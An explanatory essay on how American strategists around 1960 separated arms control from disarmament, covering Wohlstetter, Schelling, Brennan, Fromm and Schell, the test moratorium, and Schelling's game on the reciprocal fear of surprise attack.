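# Arms control as a mutual hostage arrangement instead of disarmament

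## Nuclear forces and disarmament talks before 1960

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies, whether or not it reduces their weapons. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. Around 1960 a group of American strategists separated the two. They reasoned that the United States and the Soviet Union would not give up their nuclear weapons but could still make war less likely if neither stood to gain by attacking first. Such an arrangement leaves each population exposed to the other side's retaliation, much as hostages were once used to guarantee a treaty. This reasoning influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, and several writers have since proposed something similar for the rivalry between states over artificial intelligence.

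By the end of the 1950s, the superpowers had built nuclear forces that a surprise attack might destroy on the ground, and fifteen years of disarmament talks had produced almost nothing. The strategists were reacting to both problems.

### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a punishment that outweighs its gain. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the mathematician Donald Brennan gave the example of a policeman, who deters some crime merely by walking a beat. American bombers and missiles were likewise meant to deter a Soviet nuclear attack.

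A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used its own nuclear weapons. A surprise Soviet missile attack on American bomber bases would have been a first strike. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on a submarine that the enemy cannot find.

Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons, and countervalue means aiming at its cities and industry. In June 1956 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, produced a target list for a war in 1959 that included both. The National Security Archive published the list in 2015. The counterforce targets included some 1,100 airfields, which had priority, with the bomber bases at Bykhov and Orsha in Byelorussia at the top. The list also provided for countervalue attacks, the "systematic destruction" of cities,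 and according to the National Security Archive's *How the Air Force Planned to Win World War III Against Russia* it specified "population" as a target in all of them, including Moscow, Beijing and Warsaw.

### Large arsenals, vulnerable forces

The United States had about 12,000 nuclear weapons in 1959 and more than 22,000 two years later, according to Euronews (2015). Many commentators concluded that war between the superpowers had become nearly impossible. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only if it died too.

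Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a nonprofit corporation that did research under contract to the Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), he argued that to deter an attack, a country must be able to strike back after suffering it. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that survives the attack, and the size of the force beforehand is a poor guide to how much will survive.

Wohlstetter disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the bombs would reach their targets, but an attacker with ten thousand missiles could send a thousand at each bomber. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if it had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

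Survival was only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that might have shelters. Losses compounded, so if four-fifths of a force got over each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of it would do any damage. A weapon that did well at one hurdle might also do badly at another. Missile submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to send orders to.

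The forces of the late 1950s did not look reassuring by this test. Most American striking power still consisted of bombers, most of which sat on airfields. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that on average only about 4 percent were in the air, including those on training flights without bombs, although many people believed the figure was a third. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while one Soviet intercontinental missile might cost $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of ten to one or better, so the United States could not buy safety simply by adding squadrons and bases.

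The first American missiles in Europe, Thor and Jupiter, were arguably worse. They had a range of about 1,500 miles and stood close to the Soviet Union, apparently without blast shelters, and crews could not keep their liquid-oxygen fuel loaded for long. They were well suited to making a first strike but unlikely to survive one, and Wohlstetter warned that Soviet leaders might take them as a sign that the West intended to shoot first. According to a Caltech article from about 1960, visiting British strategists made much the same complaint about the Thors in Britain.

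Warning time was also short. The new missile-detection radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, and the first, at Thule in Greenland, did not reach its scheduled capability until 30 September 1960. SAC could launch bombers on an ambiguous alarm and then recall them, but nobody could reliably recall a missile.

Wohlstetter compared the worst case to a gun duel in a western. If each side can destroy the other's forces and society by shooting first, waiting is extremely dangerous for both, whatever either of them wants. A force that can survive a first strike removes much of the pressure to strike first and lets a government take time to check whether an alarm is false.

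Wohlstetter was writing about the 1960s, and the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers then available were too high. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefing on how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American retaliation, cited an intelligence estimate of August 1958 that allowed for 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles a year after deployment began in 1959. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Eisenhower had been sceptical from the start. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records his doubt that, for at least a few years, Soviet leaders could stop fearing retaliation. So the attack Wohlstetter feared was further off than he suggested. His argument does not depend on the forecast, though, because a large arsenal in a few exposed places can still be a weak deterrent.

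### Disarmament diplomacy from the Baruch Plan to 1960

If nuclear forces were this dangerous, the obvious remedy was to get rid of them, and both governments said they wanted to. The journalist William Frye described the negotiations in *Arms Control*.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own and manage atomic industry everywhere, with the power to punish violators without a great-power veto. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the control system was working. As Moscow saw it, an authority with a pro-American majority would then run part of the Soviet economy, and the Soviet Union would never learn to make a bomb, while American scientists would still know how. The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko instead proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons. A year later he added periodic inspection of plants that would stay in national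 hands, to begin after the United States had destroyed its bombs.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first, and the dispute was never really resolved. The United States would not give up its bombs until it could check on the Soviet Union, which would not open its territory until the bombs were gone. Each government wanted the other to make its hardest concession first.

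After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, it and the United States accumulated so much plutonium and uranium that no inspector could account for all of it, even with goodwill on both sides. The French delegate Jules Moch was almost alone in saying so in the early 1950s, but the Soviet Union conceded the point in its plan of 10 May 1955. Even a small percentage error in accounting for a large stockpile could leave out enough material for many bombs. The danger grows as disarmament proceeds, because fifty hidden bombs hardly matter between countries that have thousands but could be decisive if everyone else has none. Wohlstetter argued that the more extensive the agreement, the smaller the force a cheat would need to hide.

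Frye also found a good deal of insincerity on both sides. Western governments learned to attach more inspection to an unwelcome proposal than Moscow would ever accept, and then to blame Moscow for refusing. This tactic sometimes backfired. In 1954 Britain and France suggested low ceilings on army sizes. The Soviet Union unexpectedly adopted the figures in May 1955, and within months the United States had put a reservation on all its earlier disarmament proposals. The next American offer allowed the two superpowers 2.5 million men each, a million more than the highest ceiling the United States had proposed in 1952.

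In September 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed general and complete disarmament to the UN General Assembly, meaning the abolition of all national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order. Britain, expecting the speech, had put forward a comprehensive plan the day before, and in March 1960 five Western governments brought a joint version to a ten-nation conference in Geneva. One of the first steps in the Western plan was to set up a control organisation. The Soviet government regarded control before disarmament as espionage, and the flight of an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory that May gave it no reason to reconsider. The Soviet plan of 2 June began with eliminating America's overseas bases and every means of delivering nuclear weapons. The Soviet bloc walked out of the conference on 27 June.

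Frye, an American reporter writing within months of the walkout, believed that hardly anyone involved privately thought either side really sought total disarmament, though the two governments did agree on a joint statement of disarmament principles in 1961. Whether or not Frye was right, two honest governments would also have deadlocked over inspection and sequence.

### The 1958 conference on surprise attack

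In November 1958 experts from both blocs held a smaller meeting in Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack. The meeting led to a different idea, which was that even if nobody could verify the abolition of nuclear weapons, inspectors might at least be able to watch for preparations to use them. Eisenhower had suggested mutual aerial photography, the "open skies" plan, in 1955, and the Soviet Union had suggested observers at fixed posts on the ground.

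The American and Soviet delegations agreed on nothing. The Americans had instructions to keep to technical questions, while the Soviets wanted to talk politics. The Soviets offered inspection in a zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe, but refused to discuss long-range missiles.

The American experts nevertheless came home with changed minds. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the US delegation, had defended inspection in public while growing more worried about it in private. According to the State Department record, he told Eisenhower that inspectors would learn where American forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If the inspection system then failed to give warning, it would have helped the attacker. No one could see how to monitor missile submarines, either. Kistiakowsky now favoured combining inspection with limits, such as limits on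 the total number of missiles, the number of bombers in the air at once, or the number of submarines on station.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* reports the view of William Foster, who led the delegation, that keeping Soviet missile bases secret was in effect as good as hardening them against attack. American diplomats had usually treated Soviet secrecy as an obstacle to peace. But secrecy also protected the missiles of a country that had few of them, since an inspector's map of the bases could have been used to target them.

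Wohlstetter, an adviser to the delegation, argued bluntly that aerial photographs taken from 40,000 feet under open skies could not show whether a country intended to attack, because forces on constant alert look much the same either way.

All this moved attention from how many weapons each side had to whether those weapons could survive an attack. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) that concern about surprise attack may reverse the usual disarmament view of a limit on missiles. If both sides have very few missiles, an attacker who cheats a little or shoots unusually well might destroy the other side's whole force, but if both have more, some would probably survive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling traced much of the recent change in thinking about arms control to this focus on surprise attack. Schelling noted that officials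 still classed the subject as disarmament, although it took deterrence as given and was meant to improve it.

### The people and the *Daedalus* issue

Thomas Schelling was an economist who had helped to administer the Marshall Plan, spent time at RAND and joined Harvard in 1959. In 2013 he named the Geneva conference, Wohlstetter's article and a 1957 government report on the danger of Soviet attack among the sources of this way of thinking, as Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Morton Halperin was a young political scientist at Harvard. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, had been on the delegation in Geneva. Brennan worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar at the London School of Economics, was developing similar ideas and published *The Control of the Arms Race* in 1961.

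In the late 1950s, as Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, most Americans who cared about disarmament saw military policy as a separate or even opposite matter. Anyone who spoke of common interests with Moscow risked sounding soft on communism.

Two meetings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1960 turned scattered work on arms control into a field. On 20 and 21 May, most contributors to the planned *Daedalus* issue met privately with some forty other specialists at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to debate drafts they had all read. Several contributors then rewrote their papers substantially. Wiesner chaired the editorial board, Brennan served as guest editor, and the issue came out that autumn. A Harvard-MIT summer study followed the May conference. Participants included Brennan, Schelling, Halperin, Wiesner and the physicist Hans Bethe, according to Arms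 Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012). Schelling and Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* grew partly out of that study. According to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the "Golden Age" of Arms Control*, Schelling remembered getting the book to Kennedy administration officials within two weeks of the inauguration. Many of those officials had already heard the argument in a Harvard-MIT seminar.

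The *Daedalus* authors disagreed widely. Herman Kahn, a strategist who thought the United States might need much better forces than most people supposed, imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy the earth automatically after an attack. It would be close to a perfect deterrent, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control what happened if it failed. Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, thought total disarmament impossible without an international body strong enough to coerce violators. He suggested that any agreement let its members leave at short notice, so that it would last only as long as it served them. Others wrote about world law. The editors deliberately chose authors to represent American opinion, partly because any treaty would have to get through the US Senate, and kept foreign comments for the following issue.

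The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm took the most extreme position, in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament". He proposed that one side take limited steps without waiting for a treaty, in the hope that the other would respond, though he did not expect either superpower to dismantle its forces outright. Brennan insisted in his own essay that the United States needed weapons to deter a surprise attack, but he thought advocates of such gradual steps could make a strong case, and he counted their policy as a form of arms control.

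## Arms control defined against disarmament

Brennan could count gradual unilateral steps as arms control because he defined the term very broadly. In *Arms Control* he called it a cooperative approach to armament policy. That policy included how governments develop, deploy and use weapons, as well as how many they own. The cooperation could be "tacit, partial, nebulous, or even grudging". His examples included the then-recent agreement to keep weapons out of Antarctica, the unarmed border between the United States and Canada, and the non-use of gas in the Second World War. General and complete disarmament would also qualify if achieved, as would an increase in certain weapons if it made the countries concerned safer.

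Disarmament thus became one possible form of arms control, and this usage spread quickly. In December 1962, a researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote in a Caltech magazine that disarmament was a special, and perhaps ideal, case of arms control.

### The definitions and the three aims

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the most widely used definition comes from Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They called arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They reasoned that potential enemies share a military interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that breaks out. Later writers usually shorten this to three aims: making war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Reducing the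 number of weapons is not one of these aims, though it may serve any of them.

Hedley Bull defined arms control as military cooperation between antagonistic states, and added that it might serve the interests of those states alone or of others as well. This matters to everyone outside the agreement because two superpowers could make themselves safer without making their neighbours safer. Brennan's definition refers only to the security of the participating nations.

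The authors also disagreed about whether arms control requires an agreement. Robert Bowie, in the essay after Brennan's, limited the term to agreements among several powers. Brennan acknowledged that many specialists preferred this narrower usage, but he used the term more broadly because he saw no other way to include unilateral steps like those Fromm proposed. Schelling suspected that most arms control might turn out to be informal.

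Brennan found comprehensive programmes more attractive than single measures. He thought they would match each country's needs better and might even require less inspection than a handful of separate agreements, although they had proved very hard to negotiate. Schelling wanted to judge each limited measure on its own merits, without assuming that a long series of steps would follow and justify it.

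None of this satisfied people who wanted arms control to abolish war, such as the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. Brennan thought abolition was a desirable goal but might be out of reach. Abolishing war would require either a change in national outlook that nobody knew how to achieve, or peaceful procedures that could settle disputes between Israel and the Arab states, between the two Koreas, and between France and the Algerian nationalists. Avoiding a major nuclear war in the meantime would be "profoundly useful" even if those disputes continued.

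Brennan and Schelling were both less hopeful about saving money than the third aim suggests. Brennan thought inspection would probably cost more than small cuts in weapons would save, and Schelling pointed out that replacing vulnerable forces with safer ones could raise the defence budget. Both thought the extra safety was worth the expense.

The aims can also conflict, and Schelling and Halperin's definition does not rank them. A weapon whose terrible effects make war less likely will also make any war that does occur more destructive.

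### Judging weapons by their effect on stability

According to Jervis, the new approach assumes that hostile states almost always share important military interests and that arms control does not conflict with a sensible military policy.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling listed interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. Both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage, and both could save money on programmes that merely cancelled each other out. They also wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm, panic or loss of control, or one that a third country dragged them into. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought the two governments might find it hard to reach any real understanding unless they openly acknowledged their distrust.

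This approach relies on deterrence, so it fitted badly with American officials' continued defense of limited measures as steps toward eventual disarmament. Schelling complained that nobody had faced up to the fact that protecting a nuclear force from surprise attack helps to preserve that force. He also objected to talk of "levels" of arms, as though the only choice were to raise or lower them. Governments might do better to negotiate for more, fewer, or different weapons, or for new rules for the weapons they had.

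To find out which changes would help, Schelling suggested asking which inventions one wished had failed. He asked, for example, whether people should regret that missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles, or hope that nobody would find a cheap way to track submarines. Arms control could change some of the answers. Radar cannot detect objects beyond the horizon, for example, but each country could let the other build a radar post on its soil. If it was dangerous for an attacker to know exactly how well its warheads would work against underground missile sites, the two sides could ban the tests that would show this. If further tests would help to defend those sites, there was a case for continuing them.

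Schelling acknowledged that experts would disagree about the effect of almost any measure, and that even people inside government might not follow the argument. New technology could overturn the analysis before the negotiators had finished. A single measure, small enough to analyse properly, might also favour one side so clearly that the other would refuse it, whereas the parts of a large package tend to balance out.

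According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, Schelling later concluded that negotiators had focused too much on the number of weapons and ignored their character, which he thought mattered more.

### Submarines, dirty bombs and satellites

Schelling tried out his criterion on several weapons and systems.

Missile submarines make good second-strike weapons because they are hard to find, and their crews are under less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. Schelling added that their warheads were smaller, and possibly less accurate, than those of land-based missiles, which made them less of a threat to the other side's retaliatory force. For these reasons, each country should want both to have them. But a submarine can also approach an enemy coast and fire with almost no warning. Whether that danger outweighs the benefits depends on what the missiles can hit. A submarine that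 can destroy cities but not protected missiles is a good deterrent and a poor first-strike weapon. Better accuracy would make submarines more useful for a first strike, even if the number of submarines stayed the same.

"Dirty" bombs produce heavy radioactive fallout, which is very effective as punishment. But an attacker mainly wants to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used, and fallout works too slowly to help much with that. Schelling therefore questioned whether a ban on dirty bombs would be desirable even if it could be enforced. He noted that "inhumane" weapons may have a kind of virtue, because they deter without tempting anyone to strike first.

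The logic favors dirty bombs only if preventing war, the first aim of arms control, outweighs limiting the damage if war comes, the second. Brennan reported that the fallout from a single large bomb could kill unprotected people across several thousand square miles. He also cited a hypothetical attack, prepared for congressional hearings in 1959, in which 263 bombs killed 50 million Americans. A government that keeps its bombs dirty is betting that the extra deterrence will prevent the war in which the fallout would kill people. Schelling raised the question but did not say how to weigh the two aims, and his criterion does not settle it.

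A country can use reconnaissance satellites to detect a coming attack or to aim its own. Schelling imagined a "friendly warning satellite" that turned out a year later to be an aid to surprise attack. But he also saw a case for letting rivals know more about each other. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If one has 100 and the other 150, and both know it, neither needs to build more. If the side with 100 knows only that the other has between 150 and 600, it may feel it needs more than 300, and its rival may then build more too.

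In September 1961, satellite photographs helped American intelligence sharply cut its estimate of the number of Soviet missile launchers. The photographs also showed where launchers were, and Schelling had warned that the Soviet Union might not tolerate methods that revealed so much.

His criterion shows what the two sides need to find out about a weapon before they try to ban it, and why the answer may change, but it does not provide a list of good and bad weapons.

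### The test moratorium and restraint without a treaty

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a formal ban. Schelling noticed that almost no one had publicly discussed whether more tests would make the military balance safer, and he did not think the answer was obvious. More tests might lead to better-protected forces with more reliable communications, or to better weapons for a surprise attack. Tests also showed how explosions affected missile sites, warning systems and other targets.

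The requirements for verification also kept changing. Between two rounds of talks, scientists had realised that a country might hide tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Schelling expected such surprises in every negotiation. Even if experts solved decoupling, someone might find another way to cheat the following year.

Schelling was most interested in the fact that testing had stopped even though the governments had no signed agreement and no inspectors. Each was giving up improvements to its weapons, but knew that the other was doing the same and would probably resume testing if it did. Schelling argued that this expectation also sustains a formal arms-control treaty, so the moratorium was "a genuine instance" of arms control.

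The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed two weeks later. This fits his account of what had sustained the moratorium, but it also shows how weak tacit restraint can be, since a government can end it without breaking any written promise.

Schelling found other examples. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of certain lines, apparently to avoid alarming the Soviet Union. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or harassed its strategic forces. In limited wars, the two governments tried to keep American and Soviet troops from fighting each other directly. He thought both would probably avoid using nuclear weapons in such a war, even though both officially denied that a serious limited war could stay non-nuclear.

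A limit of this kind has to be simple because, if nobody discusses it openly, each side must work it out from what the other does. An enemy can recognise "no nuclear weapons" much more easily than "only small nuclear weapons, against certain targets", which two governments are unlikely to arrive at independently. For the same reason, Schelling expected a complete halt to testing to last longer than a selective one. Simple limits are partly arbitrary and may favour one side, but they give governments less to argue about.

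Tacit restraint can also change how a country builds its forces. A government might put more of its missiles on submarines, or spend more on communications so that it does not have to react quickly in a crisis, and hope that its enemy will do the same. The enemy, however, may see only a larger budget and more missiles. Schelling thought American leaders would have to understand their own purpose and explain it consistently at home before Soviet leaders had much chance of grasping it. He doubted that the Pentagon, the foreign service and Congress could manage this for long, but thought it was worth trying.

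*The Strategy of Conflict* supported the idea of tacit bargaining partly with informal experiments, and some critics doubted how much they proved. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, compared them with similar experiments in which the psychologist Morton Deutsch created something like real hostility among the volunteers. Deutsch tentatively reached the opposite conclusion about the chances of a lasting understanding. We can't learn much from either set of volunteers about governments that can destroy each other. The test moratorium is better evidence, since real enemies restrained themselves for almost three years.

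More broadly, tacit arms control can be hard to distinguish from lack of interest. Schelling pointed out that the superpowers did not assassinate each other's leaders, but this counts as mutual restraint only if at least one of them would otherwise have wanted to. The pause in testing is a clearer case because both governments had tested before and soon did so again.

### Schelling's case against total disarmament

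Schelling conceded in 1960 that stabilised deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world. He thought it attractive only in comparison with war. But he doubted that total disarmament would lead to the peaceful world its supporters had in mind.

Schelling returned to the problem in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and again in "A world without nuclear weapons?" (2009). By 2009, abolition had returned to serious politics. Four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for it in the *Wall Street Journal*, and President Barack Obama had endorsed the goal in Prague. Schelling accepted that large reductions made sense, but complained that hardly anyone was asking whether a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

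Schelling begins by arguing that countries can rebuild the weapons they destroy. There were no nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States took about five years to invent, build and use them during the war. Schelling thought that a country like India, which already knew how to make them, might need only weeks. He compared this to the Swiss army, which hardly exists from day to day but can mobilise almost at once. Whether a country "has the bomb" therefore depends partly on how many weapons it could produce and how soon.

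Governments could also hide nuclear material. Schelling remarked that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He believed that a responsible government would keep some in reserve and would have to assume that others were doing the same.

Schelling then argued, much as Frye had about hidden bombs, that a small lead matters more when everyone has few weapons or none. He thought this explained why Americans reacted so calmly to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. They had so many weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance. Countries that felt nearly defenceless would find a new invention, or a rumour of cheating, much more alarming. The Hudson Institute's *twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, likewise rejected any disarmament plan that would give an extraordinary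 advantage to whoever had hidden some weapons.

Because of these two claims, Schelling expected a race to rearm whenever war seemed likely. Each government would fear that the others had started, so even one that wanted peace would have to hurry. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they admitted inspectors. It might also attack an enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling allowed for a better outcome, in which governments agreed to rebuild small deterrent forces under inspection. But he expected a "nervous world" in which countries kept their rebuilding plans on high alert and identified one another's laboratories as targets.

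Schelling also responded to the common claim that nations cannot possess weapons indefinitely without using them. He replied that permanent disarmament would also demand a lot of human institutions, since governments would have to give up their weapons and stop anyone from rebuilding them through every future crisis. If they could do that, he argued, perhaps they could also keep weapons without fighting. Anyone who assumes that people could manage the first but not the second "may be using a double standard".

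The claim about rebuilding is the hardest to dispute, because no treaty can abolish the knowledge of how to make bombs. The prediction of a race is less certain, because it depends on how quickly countries could rebuild, how well inspectors could watch them, and how much the first few bombs would achieve. Schelling posed much of this part of the case as questions and said he hoped they had favourable answers.

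The argument about institutions shows only that disarmament and armed peace might require similar skill. It leaves out the consequences of failure. If peace fails, a disarmed country has to rebuild its weapons before it can destroy another society, whereas a heavily armed one could destroy it the same day.

### Fromm's reply

Alongside a more radical argument, Fromm offered a practical proposal that drew on the work of the psychologist Charles Osgood. A government would announce a step in advance and carry it out without asking for a promise in return. The step should reduce but not cripple the government's ability to attack, and be easy for the enemy to match. Fromm suggested ending nuclear tests, withdrawing troops from some bases, or accepting the post-war border between Germany and Poland. If the Soviet Union responded, bigger steps could follow.

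Fromm's proposal is very close to Schelling's idea of reciprocal restraint, and it does not rebut Schelling's case against total disarmament. The main difference is that Fromm hoped the steps would end in complete disarmament on both sides, while Schelling would have been content with two secure nuclear forces. Some of Schelling's steps also involved building new weapons.

In his more radical argument, Fromm defended complete disarmament by one side, hoping the reasoning would open up new approaches even if nobody adopted the policy. He thought fear of attack was the most likely cause of nuclear war, so if one country disarmed, the other would lose its main reason to strike.

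Fromm also did not think Soviet leaders would rush to exploit their advantage. He saw them as conservative rulers of a class-ridden state, whose revolutionary slogans no longer meant much. He thought a two or three percent rise in productivity would bring them more than any conquest. If they occupied Western Europe, they would have to turn tanks and machine guns on protesting workers, which might encourage revolts in Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union itself. Fromm accused Western strategists of planning for what was possible rather than what was probable, which he compared to paranoia.

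Fromm's view of Soviet intentions challenges the claim that a small lead would be dangerous, since a lead matters less if nobody wants to use it. Brennan partly agreed. He saw overwhelming evidence that Moscow was not planning a preventive war, but he observed that a country can gain a good deal from military power just by having it, and that its intentions may change. Fromm admitted that the Soviet Union might use its superiority to expand its influence in Asia and Africa.

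The race that Schelling described can happen without an aggressor, because each government rebuilds its weapons out of fear that another might do so first. Fromm could be right about the Soviet leaders of 1960 and still have no answer to that problem. One-sided disarmament would remove the other country's fear of attack but give the country that disarmed more reason to worry.

Fromm also denied that people could live with nuclear weapons in any worthwhile sense. Even if deterrence worked, he wrote, constant danger would make people callous and indifferent to their own values, and they would lose their freedom anyway. This directly answered Schelling's argument about institutions. Fromm's prediction was much too strong, because the Western democracies lived under the nuclear threat for another three decades and remained democracies.

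Fromm was more convincing when he compared risks. He believed that disarmament was far less dangerous than a continuing arms race. He had no way to measure either danger, but he was right to ask how bad failure would be as well as how likely it was.

### Jonathan Schell and weaponless deterrence

In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell agreed that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, but he based his plan for abolishing the weapons on that fact. If every former nuclear power could rebuild its weapons, a country that broke the agreement could expect the others to rebuild theirs, and this would deter cheating. The idea became known as weaponless deterrence.

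The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* summarised Schell's plan, in which countries would first freeze their arsenals, then agree to abolish them, and finally build defences against nuclear attack. The order makes sense because after abolition the defences would have to stop only the few weapons a cheat had hidden or rebuilt. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books added that Schell hoped countries could stay ready to rearm in about a month. He did not want a world government or an international police force to enforce the agreement. Governments would keep to it, according to a review in the same magazine that quoted him, because they knew that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage".

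Schell's plan accepts Schelling's first premise but rejects the conclusion that rearmament would be a constant danger. Still, the two writers' views overlapped. Schelling had written about deterrence under total disarmament more than twenty years earlier, and in 2009 he described how former nuclear powers might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament. But he expected this arrangement to be much less stable than Schell did.

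The reviewer, the British scientist Solly Zuckerman, dismissed the plan as a proposal to "agree to agree". When the reader complained that he had ignored weaponless deterrence, Zuckerman replied that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons and that no country could rearm in a month after giving up everything it had. The first objection is about what governments would accept, and has little bearing on whether the plan would work if they accepted it. The second is more serious, although Schelling thought experienced countries could rebuild within weeks.

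McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* in a peace newspaper, objected that the book's plan still relied on deterrence and did not lead decisively away from annihilation. That is true, but anyone who accepts that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will survive has to say what would stop a country from using it.

The main difficulty is that the ability to rebuild must survive an attack. Wohlstetter's point about bombers applies equally to a laboratory or a store of plutonium. If a country secretly finished a few bombs and used them on its rivals' facilities, those rivals might be unable to retaliate. To prevent this, they would need to scatter and protect their facilities, or have defences good enough to stop the first attack. If countries could rebuild quickly, they could respond to a cheat more easily, but inspectors would have less time to detect one.

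Some evidence suggests that countries can live calmly with the ability to build nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Reaching Zero* cites a State Department estimate that about fifty countries could build one if they chose, and Japan could do so quickly. These countries are not all racing to build weapons or planning to bomb one another's laboratories. But other countries already have nuclear weapons, and Japan has American protection, so we cannot infer from this how the United States and Russia would act in a crisis if neither had any.

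In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Alex Bollfrass, who worked on nuclear disarmament at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, challenged Schelling's claim about small leads more directly. He argued that a handful of bombs would not let a country dominate the world. Drawing on the writer Ward Wilson, he pointed out that destroying cities has rarely decided wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon.

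This weakens the idea that the first country to rearm could demand surrender. It does not address an attack on a rival's nuclear facilities, which might need only a few bombs and would not require defeating an army. Bollfrass also assumed that countries would settle their worst disputes and agree on how to punish cheats before disarming. These steps may well be necessary to reach zero, but relations can worsen again afterwards.

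Bollfrass was right, however, to compare this danger with the danger in the existing world. A war that began without nuclear weapons might end with each side using the first few it could build. That would be terrible, but would probably kill far fewer people than a war fought with thousands. Schelling gave good reasons to think abolition could make a nuclear crisis more likely. But he did not show that abolition would be worse on balance, since making war less destructive was one of the aims he and Halperin had set for arms control.

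## Stability: taking away the advantage of striking first

Schelling preferred two secure nuclear forces to total disarmament because he thought they would remove the most dangerous reason for starting a war. He worried less about a government calmly deciding to attack than about two governments that wanted peace but came to fear imminent attack from each other. The idea of stability came from his attempt to work out when that fear would become uncontrollable.

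### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first to save himself. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to fire before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too.

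Schelling first published this analysis as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The historian Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) describes the fears of the time. By October 1957 the Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Bombers that can take off quickly are hard to destroy on the ground, but they will sometimes take off because of a false alarm. In April 1958 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, imagined American bombers taking off because of a mistaken radar signal and meeting Soviet bombers over the Arctic. Each side would take the other's bombers as proof that an attack had begun.

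Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could build on each other even if both governments calculated carefully. He began with a simple game in which each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5, so neither has any basic reason to want war. But each has a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. Suppose each side expects the other to plan on waiting. If the probability is 0.2 on each side, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, planning to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

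Schelling found a threshold at a probability of 0.5, where he had expected a gradual spiral of fear. Below that level, each side can see that the other has no need to attack in self-defence, so suspicion doesn't build. If either side's probability rises above it, the other will strike to protect itself, and because both know this, both attack at once.

He concluded from the game that a country may, oddly, gain by limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

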